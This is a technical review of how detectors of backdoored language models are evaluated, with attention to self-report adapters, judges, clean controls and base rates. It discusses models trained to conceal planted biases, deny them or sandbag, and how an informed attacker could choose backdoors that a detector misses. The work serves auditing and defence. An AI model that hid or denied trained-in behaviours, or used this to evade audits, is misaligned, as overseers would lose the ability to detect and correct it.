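In medical testing, researchers can try to measure what share of a population's cases belongs to each type, but with backdoors those shares depend partly on the attacker. An attacker who knows that a detector finds 90% of one type of backdoor and 40% of another can choose the second, so the detector's sensitivity against that attacker is 40%. An average across types is more suitable for hidden fine-tuning that nobody designed to escape detection, such as an undisclosed habit that a contractor introduced by accident.

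Reporting results by stratum also requires more models than most studies have. With only ten poisoned models in a stratum, a detector with a true sensitivity of 74% would still find all ten about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not show that sensitivity is close to 100%.

### What a representative test set would contain

A better test set would cover the features in the earlier table deliberately:

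- **Strength of training.** It would include backdoors that barely work and backdoors trained far past the point where they work. Researchers would measure every model's attack success rate and keep the weak ones as a separate stratum.
- **Triggers.** Some models would respond to an exact phrase, some to similar phrases, and some to a topic or situation. Others would have hidden behaviours with no trigger.
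- **Behaviours.** Some kinds of behaviour would be absent from all the data used to build the detector. The set would include models with several related behaviours as well as models with one.
- **Training methods.** The same behaviour would appear in LoRA adapters of several ranks and in fully fine-tuned models, with different learning rates and different kinds of training data.
- **Denial.** Models would come in pairs that differ only in whether they were trained to deny the behaviour. This would separate the effect of denial from the other differences that AuditBench combines.
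- **Clean models.** Their training would vary in the same ways as that of the poisoned ones, to expose false alarms like those in Khilar's experiments.

Testing every combination of the six features in the earlier table, with three levels for each, would require 3⁶ = 729 kinds of poisoned model, or 7,290 models with ten of each kind. Changing one feature at a time from a standard recipe would require only 13 kinds, or a manageable 130 models, but it would miss effects that depend on a combination of features. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that such effects are common, because the damage from aggressive or conservative training varied with the detector, the dataset and the trigger. Adding a random sample of combinations to the 130 models would give at least some chance of noticing these effects.

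The people who build the detector shouldn't build the final test set. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing a medical test on one group of people and evaluating it on another, and TrojAI applied the same principle with its hidden models. In an audit, the developers would also have to fix the threshold, and the questions in a self-report test, before seeing any of the final models. A separate team could then try to plant backdoors that the finished detector misses. It could report these results separately, because they estimate how well the detector does against an informed attacker rather than on average.

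## How a set of answers becomes a verdict

After questioning a model, an auditor has a set of answers, often several hundred, and must either accept or reject the model. A self-report test has no sensitivity or specificity until someone fixes a rule for turning the answers into that decision, even if the set of test models is perfect.

The rule has four parts: the questions, the number of answers to collect, a judge that labels each answer as suspicious or not, and a threshold. In its simplest form, the auditor flags a model if

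(J(a₁) + J(a₂) + … + J(aₙ)) / n ≥ t

Here a₁ to aₙ are the answers, J(a) is 1 if the judge finds an answer suspicious and 0 if not, and t is the threshold. Lowering t catches more poisoned models but also falsely flags more clean ones. Changing the questions or the judge can matter as much, so two auditors with the same adapter may in effect be running different tests.

### Scoring rules that need the right answer

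Researchers have scored reporting adapters with several rules, which can give very different numbers for the same adapter.

| What counts as a success | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An answer matches the planted behaviour | answer | SAR on the model that switches to French: 57% |
| Any of five answers to the same question matches | question | the same SAR answers: 89% |
| Any of five predictions, summarised from all the answers, matches | run | introspection adapter on the cipher models: 57.8% |
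| Any of an investigating agent's ten guesses matches | run | agent with an introspection adapter on AuditBench: 59% |
| At least one answer matches | model | introspection adapter on AuditBench: 50 of 56 models, or 89% |

Kutsyk and Zieliński prefer the any-of-five rule because one informative answer per question is enough for an auditor to act on. That is true only if the auditor can tell which of the five answers is informative.

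All five rules compare the answers with the planted behaviour. The judge is a language model that receives a description of that behaviour and decides whether an answer matches it. Shenoy and colleagues instruct their judge to be fairly generous. For example, if a model withholds information from users who might harm animals, a prediction that it will bring animal welfare into every subject counts as correct. Scoring answers against a known behaviour is a reasonable way to compare adapters, but a real auditor can't do it because they don't know what the behaviour is.

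The summarising method for the cipher models is closer to what an auditor could do, because it looks for recurring claims without access to the true behaviour. But its instructions require exactly five predictions, so it can't report that it found nothing. AuditBench's agent makes ten guesses, so it can't clear a model either.

Scoring against one planted behaviour can also penalise a correct finding. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama model's quirks, so an agent that discovers one gets no credit for it.

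An auditor could avoid the judge by asking yes-or-no questions about a list of worrying behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues trained one version of their adapter partly on such questions, and it was over 90% accurate at saying whether a model had a named behaviour. But a longer list makes a false "yes" more likely. If clean models had a 5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, independently, 92% of them would give at least one false "yes" on a list of 50 behaviours.

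### One result, several sensitivities

In their sandbagging experiment, Shenoy and colleagues had a language model count any claim of deliberate underperformance, whatever the details. An auditor could apply the same rule in practice. They used it because the adapter's answers did not describe the real behaviour cleanly. A typical answer claimed that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the prompt included a password, which copied the pattern of the adapter's own training examples. The two sandbagging models came from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten other detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably.

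This count gave the earlier rates of 33.0% for the sandbagging models and 15.8% for the comparison models. A single suspicious answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 33.0 / 15.8 = 2.1. With several answers per model, the result depends on the threshold. The table assumes that the answers are independent and that all models in a group have the same rate.

| Rule | Sandbagging models flagged | Comparison models flagged | Likelihood ratio |
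|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, and it is suspicious | 33.0% | 15.8% | 2.1 |
| At least one of five | 86.5% | 57.7% | 1.5 |
| At least two of five | 53.2% | 18.0% | 3.0 |
| At least three of five | 20.5% | 3.1% | 6.7 |

The any-of-five figures come from 1 − 0.670⁵ and 1 − 0.842⁵. This rule has by far the highest sensitivity, but a flag from it is weaker evidence than a suspicious answer to a single question, because the comparison models also get five chances to say something suspicious. Requiring three suspicious answers makes a flag much stronger evidence but misses four out of five sandbagging models.

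On the same assumptions, with 100 answers per model, flagging every model that gives at least 24 suspicious answers would catch about 98% of the sandbagging models and wrongly flag only about 2% of the others. It is hard to believe that more questions alone could make such a weak signal so reliable, and the assumption most likely to be wrong is that the answers are independent.

The researchers had no benign models of that size to use as controls, so they used AuditBench models that had other hidden behaviours. The ratio of 2.1 therefore helps an auditor decide whether a poisoned model sandbags or does something else, but not whether a model is poisoned, since nobody measured how often a clean model would make the same claims.

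Shenoy and colleagues also warn that the sandbagging models may share some incidental feature with the adapter's training examples, such as a style of response, and that a wider set of comparison models might vary more. The choice of questions affected the answers too. One of the two models had decoy behaviours, and the adapter often reported those instead, especially when the question was about quirks in general rather than harmful behaviour.

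### Why many answers are not many cases

Answers from the same model tend to resemble one another. If fine-tuning happened to leave one model inclined to talk about passwords, that inclination will affect many of its answers. Asking it another hundred questions measures the inclination more precisely, but gives no information about other models. Statisticians call this clustering, and they allow for it by calculating an effective sample size:

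n_eff = K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

K is the number of models, m is the number of answers from each, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. When ρ is 0, every answer counts as a separate observation, and when ρ is 1, all the answers from one model count as a single observation.

Suppose ρ is 0.3. If an auditor asks 56 models 100 questions each, the 5,600 answers are worth only about 182 independent ones. Asking each model 1,000 questions raises that to just 186, because the effective number of answers cannot exceed K / ρ. With two sandbagging models, the limit is below seven, however many questions the auditor asks.

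Repeated answers to one question are also correlated. At a match rate of 57%, independent answers from the French-switching model would have included at least one match in five for 98.5% of the questions. The observed figure was 89%, which suggests some questions draw out the behaviour much more reliably than others.

Models can be clustered too. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, with four models for each. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times per model, or 64 times per behaviour. The agent, using only ordinary conversation, identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. The average over all 896 runs therefore depends heavily on which 14 behaviours the researchers chose, and adding a fifteenth would be more informative than another hundred runs on the existing ones.

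Kutsyk and Zieliński calculate their confidence intervals over the 100 questions they put to a single model. SAR's hit rate of 0.90 on the French-switching model has a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.94, which estimates how well SAR would do with similar questions to the same model. An auditor wants to know how often SAR would work on a new model, and so needs an interval calculated over models. SAR's hit rate was above 0.10 for all seven models with hidden behaviours. If that counted as detection, the same formula would give an interval of 65% to 100% for seven successes out of seven, and 34% to 100% for two out of two.

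Researchers who want to keep using individual answers can get a more realistic confidence interval by resampling. They would draw whole models at random from their collection, keep all the answers from each, recalculate the result, and repeat this many times. For AuditBench, they should draw whole behaviours instead of whole models.

### Training an adapter to accuse less

Raising the threshold makes a test stricter. So does training the adapter on more harmless models, which lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6% in Shenoy and colleagues' experiments.

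That is a loss of more than a third of the correct reports. The extra training might still be worthwhile if false reports fell by more, but the researchers don't give false-report rates for adapters trained with and without the harmless models. Suppose the adapter originally made false reports in 20% of answers from clean models, giving a report a likelihood ratio of 40.5 / 20 = 2.0. If the extra training cut false reports to 5%, the ratio would rise to 5.1. If it cut them only to 15%, the ratio would fall to 1.7, so the adapter would make fewer correct reports and each report would be weaker evidence. The ratio would stay the same if false reports fell to 12.6%.

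The adapter in the sandbagging experiment had no harmless role-play models in its training set. It did have examples of sandbagging, which Shenoy and colleagues included after finding that they improved the results on the two test models. The 33.0% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the adapter partly for its performance on those two models.

Pressing a model to confess can produce false confessions, the opposite of the effect of training on harmless examples. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool that shifts a model's activations in the direction associated with honesty. The altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. Its success rate was 22.3% with the tool and 35.5% without it.

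### A test that ends in pass or fail

One form of self-report gives a verdict directly. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers a user. They then switch it on and prompt the model to review its answer. The review ends with "PASS" or "FAIL", so scoring it requires no separate judge or description of the hidden behaviour.

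To make the training examples, a stronger language model wrote tasks with two system prompts, one neutral and one designed to encourage misbehaviour. It compared the answers given under each prompt and wrote the reviews. The examples cover topics such as flattery, jailbreaks and made-up statistics.

The main test used the reward-model sycophant, the model trained to conceal its 52 planted biases. Half of the answers under review showed one of the biases.

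| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophant without an adapter | 0% | 0% | none |
| Ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 1.7% | 27 |
| Sycophant with the best adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% | 21 |
| Sycophant with an adapter that is off while it rereads the answer | 96.6% | 22.0% | 4.4 |

The headline accuracy of 96% is the average of the best adapter's 96.6% on biased answers and 95.3% on clean ones. The last two rows have the same detection rate, but the bottom row has almost five times as many false alarms. The ordinary Llama model, which has no information about the planted biases, has the highest likelihood ratio but misses more than half of the biased answers.

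These rates describe answers from one planted model, so they aren't the sensitivity and specificity of a test for poisoned models. Dietz and colleagues also tried two to four wordings of the review prompt for each version of the adapter and reported the best. For versions trained on the sycophant's own answers, the wording changed accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

An auditor still needs a rule for judging the whole model from its individual answers. Suppose the adapter wrongly fails 4.7% of a clean model's answers, independently, and the auditor rejects any model that gets at least one "FAIL" in 20 answers. The auditor would then reject 62% of clean models. Requiring more FAILs would reject fewer clean models, but it could also miss a poisoned model that misbehaves only occasionally. If one answer in ten is bad and the adapter fails 96.6% of bad answers, it would fail only about 14%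 of the model's answers overall. If a backdoor's trigger never comes up, there is no bad answer to review.

Dietz and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by switching the adapter on in an empty conversation and prompting the model to talk about itself. In many cases it listed biases it really had, which is encouraging, but they don't report how often this worked.

The verdict doesn't always match the review above it. In many cases the model accurately described how it had exploited a bias, argued that this was legitimate, and ended with "PASS". Dietz and colleagues suggest that the written reviews are more reliable than the flags. But scoring the reviews would require a judge again, and might also produce more false positives.

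It is also unclear how much of this is self-report. *Ablating Split Personality Training*, by a member of the original team, describes training the adapter on a clean Llama model that had never learned the biases. That version detected the biased answers about as well, although false alarms varied between versions. Its reviews criticized irrelevant padding and never mentioned a reward model, whereas some of the sycophant's reviews named the fictional study behind its biases. The sycophant's reviews seem to include some information about the model itself, but the pass-or-fail verdict doesn't depend on it.

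The same follow-up found that the adapter was just as accurate when trained to give only the verdict, with no written review. It also tested six wordings of the question. An untrained Llama model's accuracy ranged from 55% to 77% depending on the wording, on a test where guessing would score 50%. The trained versions stayed above 92% for every wording.

### When the judge is wrong

Open-ended answers need a judge, and judges make mistakes. For example, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a Split Personality adapter on Dietz and colleagues' public data and applied it to their French-switching model. Their judge found a correct report for 44 of 100 questions, but the number fell to zero when they also required the matching text to contain "French" or "France". In the reviews they inspected, the judge had accepted vague statements about hidden patterns of behaviour as a match. The same requirement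 only reduced SAR's score from 90 to 85.

They then checked their judge against six raters: the first author, three volunteers and two AI models. The raters saw 173 answers, but not the judge's verdicts or which adapter had produced each answer. The majority of the human raters agreed with 64% of the judge's positive verdicts, and the judge found 80% of the answers that the majority accepted. The judge therefore reported about 25% more matches than the humans did (0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25).

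The raters' verdicts can be used to correct a match rate:

corrected rate = j × q₁ + (1 − j) × q₀

Here j is the share of answers that the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of those that raters also accept, and q₀ is the share of the judge's rejected answers that raters would have accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of answers. The human majority agreed with 64% of its acceptances and 87% of its rejections, so q₁ is 0.64 and q₀ is 0.13. The corrected rate is 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.13, or about 16%. So a judge that is too generous overall can still understate a low match rate, because when it rejects most answers, even a small share of wrong rejections can outnumber its wrong acceptances.

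Something like this happened with a model trained to answer with the former German names of cities, which also began to bring up German nationalism. The judge accepted 3% of SAR's answers and 9% of the older introspection adapter's. After correction the rates were 40% and 15%, which put SAR ahead. Correction didn't change the order for the other six behaviours. These corrections are rough, because each is based on about seven answers per adapter for each kind of verdict.

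The judge's reliability also varied with the behaviour. Raters confirmed its positive verdicts in 25 of 28 votes for the French-switching model, but in only 3 of 29 for a model trained to phrase everything as a request for cooperation, so a single correction wouldn't suit both. The first author and the AI raters agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the judge. This suggests that the judge repeats the same kinds of mistake, which collecting more answers wouldn't average out.

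With an unknown model, the judge has to decide whether an answer claims a distinctive behaviour at all. The nearest available evidence for this task is Kutsyk and Zieliński's check on made-up behaviours. Raters agreed with at least 80% of their judge's "made up" labels, but the judge caught only 51% to 56% of the reports that the raters considered made up. After correction using all the raters, the share of SAR's answers that reported a made-up behaviour rose from 29% to 35%, while the older adapter's stayed at 59%. An auditor using a similar judge to measure false alarms could underestimate them.

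## How often clean models are accused

Studies of self-report seldom measure specificity, the share of clean models that a test correctly clears. Researchers who build reporting adapters mainly want to know whether an adapter can find a planted behaviour, so they plant one in nearly every model they test. An auditor who screens suppliers' models probably sees mostly clean ones, and each false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation or the rejection of a clean model.

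Shenoy and colleagues say that their adapter has a high false-positive rate, but they don't quantify it. Even when a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to report some of them. The problem is worst with the unmodified base model, where many reports describe behaviours from the training set that the model doesn't have.

The training method probably explains this. Every model in the training bank has a behaviour to describe, so the adapter is never trained on an example where the right answer is that there is nothing to report. The DPO stage trains it to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones, but never to prefer no description over either. Some questions, such as "Which potentially harmful tendency is most characteristic of how you operate?", also presuppose a fault, so a clean model can answer truthfully only by rejecting the question.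 Shenoy and colleagues suggest that future adapters could learn to abstain.

SAR, the adapter that Kutsyk and Zieliński train separately for each model, has a similar bias. Its training questions come with partial answers for the model to complete, one of which begins "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that". The model therefore practices naming something unusual about itself but never practices answering that there is nothing to report.

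### Invented behaviours

Kutsyk and Zieliński give the most detailed account of what adapters say when they are wrong. They had a language model sort every answer that missed the target behaviour into one of five groups:

- an invented behaviour, meaning a distinctive claim that doesn't match the target
- a claim that names part of the real behaviour
- an ordinary claim that any assistant might make, such as having a knowledge cut-off date
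- an answer that performs the behaviour instead of describing it
- incoherent text

Only the first group, invented behaviours, misleads an auditor. Across eight models and 4,000 answers per adapter, invented behaviours made up 59% of answers with the older introspection adapter and 29% with SAR. The older adapter's rate was at least 99% on two models, one that switches to French and one that phrases everything as a request for cooperation. SAR's rate was lower on six of the eight models, and on the other two the older adapter was nearly always right. Labels from independent raters put the older adapter's overall rate at 1.3 to 1.7 times SAR's, a smaller gap than the judge's labels showed.

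Both adapters often produced reports with the right behaviour but a made-up trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish" for switching languages.

Specificity depends only on clean models, and this experiment had one. The other seven models had planted behaviours, so an invented behaviour in one of them is a wrong description, not a false alarm. Subtracting 59% and 29% from 100% therefore does not give specificities.

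The rates are also measured per answer, and the same rate can lead an auditor to wrongly flag very different numbers of clean models. Suppose two adapters each invent behaviours in 30% of answers from clean models. The first does so in 30% of each model's answers, and the second in all the answers from 30% of the models and none from the rest. If the auditor flags a model when at least half its answers are suspicious, the first adapter has a specificity of 100% and the second 70%. If one suspicious answer in a hundred is enough, the first adapter's specificity falls to almost zero, while the second's stays at 70%.

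The one clean model was fine-tuned on 3,300 ordinary instructions with answers written by people. The researchers treated its tendency to give thorough answers as the trait it should report, and they counted a question as a match if any of five answers mentioned it. The model matched on 55% of questions without an adapter, 72% with SAR and 36% with the older adapter. With the older adapter, at least 320 of its 500 answers missed the trait, and most of those, more than 160, described invented quirks. An auditor who flagged any model that made a distinctive claim in a fifth of its answers would have wrongly flagged this one.

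An auditor could reduce false accusations by first running the adapter on a group of clean models and recording the false reports it produces. If 20% of a suspect model's answers include the claim that it downplays medical emergencies, that is weak evidence when 18% of clean models' answers include the same claim. Khilar's weight statistic needed the same kind of correction. A good baseline would require many clean models built on the same base model as the suspect.

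### What counts as a clean model

Measuring false alarms assumes that researchers can recognise a clean model. In a post on detecting poisoned models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that every model contains a nearly infinite number of things resembling backdoors. For example, if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. The phrase works much like a trigger, but nobody objects because the behaviour is harmless. They conclude that a search for arbitrary backdoors will probably produce many false positives, and that a defender has to know which misbehaviour to look for.

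A clean model could truthfully say yes when asked whether it behaves unusually on specific prompts. This is a serious objection to self-report, because one of its attractions is that the auditor doesn't need to know the behaviour in advance. Kutsyk and Zieliński's judge treats some claims as ordinary, including "I respond in the user's language". But that differs only in degree from the planted habit of adding French phrases when a prompt contains some French, so the test's specificity depends partly on what the judge counts as ordinary.

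Hughes and colleagues' conclusion is too strong when the auditor has a trusted base model. Behaviors that the suspect model shares with its base can't come from the fine-tuning, so the auditor can ignore them and focus on the differences. Without a trusted base, it is much harder to tell which behaviors the fine-tuning added.

Some differences are accidental, such as natural trojans, which a model learns from data nobody has tampered with. TrojAI's evaluators note that very few researchers have studied these in language models, so most of the evidence comes from the programme's earlier rounds. In 12 of those rounds, they looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. Their counts add up to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%, and the share per round ranged from 1% to 14%.

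In some rounds, these models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to provoke mistakes. In one round, half of them had learned from the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. But many models with the same settings caused no errors, and Reese and colleagues don't claim that the settings were responsible. Still, the pattern suggests that specificity also has a spectrum problem, because the result depends on which clean models the researchers include.

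The evaluators also checked whether natural weaknesses made the "clean" label meaningless. They searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign recognition models misread a sign, and found them for clean models too. But excluding patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, no patch resembling a real trigger worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that the labels were still valid. However, they used a favourable round, since most teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models.

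Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves harmless quirks, and some are real changes that an adapter should detect. Suppose a supplier trains a customer-service model to steer conversations back to the company's products. A report of this habit exposes hidden fine-tuning only if the supplier hasn't told the auditor about it. The model is identical either way, so researchers can't label it clean or poisoned without saying what the auditor already knows.

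A test can also return a verdict that neither clearly accuses a model nor clears it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that returns "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labeled none of five clean models backdoored but all five suspicious, in one case because of an anomaly involving the name of the Windows calculator program. Its specificity on these models is 100% if "suspicious" counts as a pass and 0% if it counts as a flag.

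### When the labels are wrong

If some models labelled clean have a hidden behaviour, and some labelled poisoned never learned theirs, both error rates will be wrong. Let Se and Sp be the test's true sensitivity and specificity. Let v be the share of "poisoned" models that are really clean, and u the share of "clean" models that are really poisoned. If the test's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling mistakes, then

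apparent sensitivity = (1 − v) × Se + v × (1 − Sp)

apparent specificity = (1 − u) × Sp + u × (1 − Se)

If 20% of the "poisoned" models in a study never learned their behaviour and 5% of the "clean" ones have a hidden behaviour, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90% will appear to have a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 86.5%. Its apparent likelihood ratio will be 4.9 instead of 8. In Bulut's side experiment, 35 of 64 models failed to learn their hidden rule. If the labels had gone unchecked, the same test's apparent sensitivity would have been 42%.

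Wrong labels can also make a test look better than it is if the test and the labels depend on similar evidence. Suppose 100 of 200 models have backdoors, and researchers label the models using behavioural tests that find only 80 of them. A detector that works in a similar way flags 72 of those 80, none of the other 20, and 10 of the 100 clean models. Its true sensitivity is 72%, but its reported sensitivity will be 90% (72 of 80). Its reported specificity will also be too high, at about 92% instead of 90%, because the 20 backdoored models that both methods missed are counted as clean models that the detector correctly passed.

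Researchers often re-examine models that were labeled clean but flagged by a detector, and sometimes find that the detector was right. Correcting only those labels lowers the false positive count, but any backdoored models that the detector missed are still counted as clean. A fairer check would also re-examine a random sample of the models labeled clean that the detector did not flag.

### How little a few clean models prove

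Even with perfect labels, a small control group says little about how often a test gives false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n independent clean models all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with seeing no false alarms:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test flags none of 13 clean models, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 21%. A test that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear 13 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. The table gives this bound for several control groups, with the equivalent calculation for the one study that had false alarms.

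| Control group | False alarms | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any single control model that passes | 0 of 1 | 95% |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, if "suspicious" counts as a pass | 0 of 5 | 45% |
| Khilar, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each model family | 0 of 50 | 6% |
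| Bulut | 7 of 320 | 4% |

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm, and to show that it is below 1% they would need 299. That is a lot of models if every control has to be fine-tuned, but an auditor who expects few poisoned models needs that precision.

The bounds account only for sampling error. They are valid only if the controls are a random sample of the clean models an auditor will meet, which is rarely true when one team has trained all the controls with the same recipe. Testing fifty similar adapters gives a precise estimate of the false positive rate for that kind of adapter, but the estimate may be poor for other kinds.

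### Clean models matched to poisoned ones

A better design pairs each kind of poisoned model with a clean one that differs from it as little as possible. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this for about 800 backdoored models built on six base models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, and others call unsafe messages safe or write negatively about everything or about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, names for Joe Biden and a style of slang. For every configuration, the researchers also fine-tuned a control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

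A matched control helps separate the effects of poisoning from those of fine-tuning. If a detector flags both models in a pair, it is probably reacting to something in the ordinary training. A comparison with an untouched base model, like Hasan and Hossain's, can't separate the two effects.

Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model. In their main test, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often they produced the misbehaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations and in the top three in 17. An auditor would do worse if the trigger wasn't on the list. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one and produced general-purpose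 jailbreaks instead.

Random strings often produced the same behaviour as the trigger. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, but the median random token also did so 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to misclassify unsafe messages, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat a successful string as evidence that someone can draw out the behaviour, not as proof that anybody planted a trigger. They add that a model so easy to jailbreak is abnormal, so an auditor might reasonably reject it anyway.

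They also tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by calculating

ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c / σ₁ without it

Here σ₁ measures how strongly small changes to the prompt alter the influence of the model's weights on a behaviour such as refusal. The researchers expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism, which would make σ₁ fall. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives a threshold of 0.70 elsewhere, so the filter still needs testing with a threshold fixed in advance.

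Some of the apparent false leads did activate the backdoor. A model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. The scoring counts every string except the planted trigger as a negative, even though an auditor who found "Barack Obama" could use it to activate the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues also used the controls to measure side effects. On three general tests of ability, the average scores of backdoored models stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of their matched controls. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, some differed by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such differences as a warning sign, but measuring them this way requires a matched clean model, which they assume a defender doesn't have.

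ToxScreen has what is needed to measure specificity, but its main results rank candidate strings and don't classify each model. Its controls also lack the harmless, narrow habits that might confuse a reporting adapter. A harder set would include models trained to do something odd but harmless, such as answering in rhyme when a user mentions the sea.

Hughes and colleagues did not test self-report, but some of their models use Llama 3.3 70B, so matched pairs like theirs could supply the benign controls that Shenoy and colleagues lacked. Running Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on such pairs, with a fixed rule for flagging a model, would give a direct estimate of how often it flags clean models.

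### An experiment with no false alarms

Self-report doesn't always produce false alarms. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. On some trials he added a vector representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on control trials he added nothing. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński's summary, the models detected about 20% of the insertions and never claimed to detect one on a control trial. When a model did detect an insertion, it reported it before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

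Later experiments reproduced the low false-positive rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false positives in 30 control trials with a Qwen model or in 50 with a Llama model. If the trials are treated as independent, these results are compatible with true rates of up to 9.5% for the Qwen model and 5.8% for the Llama model. Because they come from repeated trials on two models, they don't show how much the rate varies between models.

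In the same paper, models often noticed that something had been inserted but named the wrong concept, frequently apples. An auditor could still use such an answer to flag a model, but not to find out what is wrong with it. At some layers, the insertion seemed to make the model more likely to say yes to a particular prompt without enabling it to detect the change. Control trials can't reveal this bias because nothing is inserted in them.

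These experiments differ from an audit in ways that favour a low false-positive rate. Macar and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that half the trials are controls, which makes it clear that "no" is an acceptable answer. The reference standard is also nearly perfect, because the experimenter decides on each trial whether to insert anything. For a reporting adapter, the closest equivalent to a control trial is the unmodified base model, and Shenoy and colleagues' adapter produces the most fabricated reports on that model.

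A clean fine-tuned model falls between an injection trial and a control trial, because training has changed its activations but nobody has planted a hidden behaviour. If any change in activations makes a model more likely to answer yes, a test could have no false alarms on untouched models but many on harmlessly fine-tuned ones, which are the clean models an auditor is most likely to question.

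## What a positive result means when poisoned models are rare

The invented test in the first section has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A model it flagged had an 89% chance of being poisoned, but only because half the models in that example were poisoned. Suppose an auditor runs the same test on 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 999 | 1,007 |
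| Not flagged | 2 | 8,991 | 8,993 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 8/1,007, or 0.8%. The test is no worse than before, since a flag still makes the odds of poisoning 8 times higher. But poisoned models are so rare that this only raises the odds from 1:999 to 8:999.

A pass is also less informative than it seems. Two of the 8,993 models that pass are poisoned, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is poisoned from 0.1% to about 0.02%. The auditor could truthfully say that 99.98% of the approved models are clean, but that is only slightly higher than the 99.9% of all the tested models that are clean.

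Even if the test caught all ten poisoned models, its positive predictive value would rise only to 1.0%. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99%, with the sensitivity still at 80%, would bring it to 7.4%. Most work on reporting adapters aims to raise sensitivity.

### The base-rate argument

Psychologists faced the same problem with their tests. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rates alone. They also complained that published studies almost never gave the base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard.

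The invented test fails it badly. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives the share of correct decisions, which he calls the hit rate, as

hit rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

where p is the prevalence. With 10 poisoned models in 10,000, the hit rate is 90.0%. An auditor who approved every model without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. For a rare condition, a test beats that policy only if it produces more true alarms than false ones, which is the same as a positive predictive value above 50%. The invented test gets there only when more than one model in nine is poisoned.

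*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the standard reference in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an intrusion. If a detector catches all of these records and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. Catching only 70% of them lowers that share to 58%, whereas catching them all with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

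He also found no experiments on how people respond to false alarms in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The auditor in the table would investigate about 125 clean models for every poisoned one, and might be paying little attention by the time the poisoned one came up.

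### How common poisoned models are

Nobody has measured what share of language models, public or privately supplied, contain trained-in backdoors, so the 1 in 1,000 used here is an assumption. Some large scans of public repositories exist, but they look for malicious code in model files rather than trained-in backdoors.

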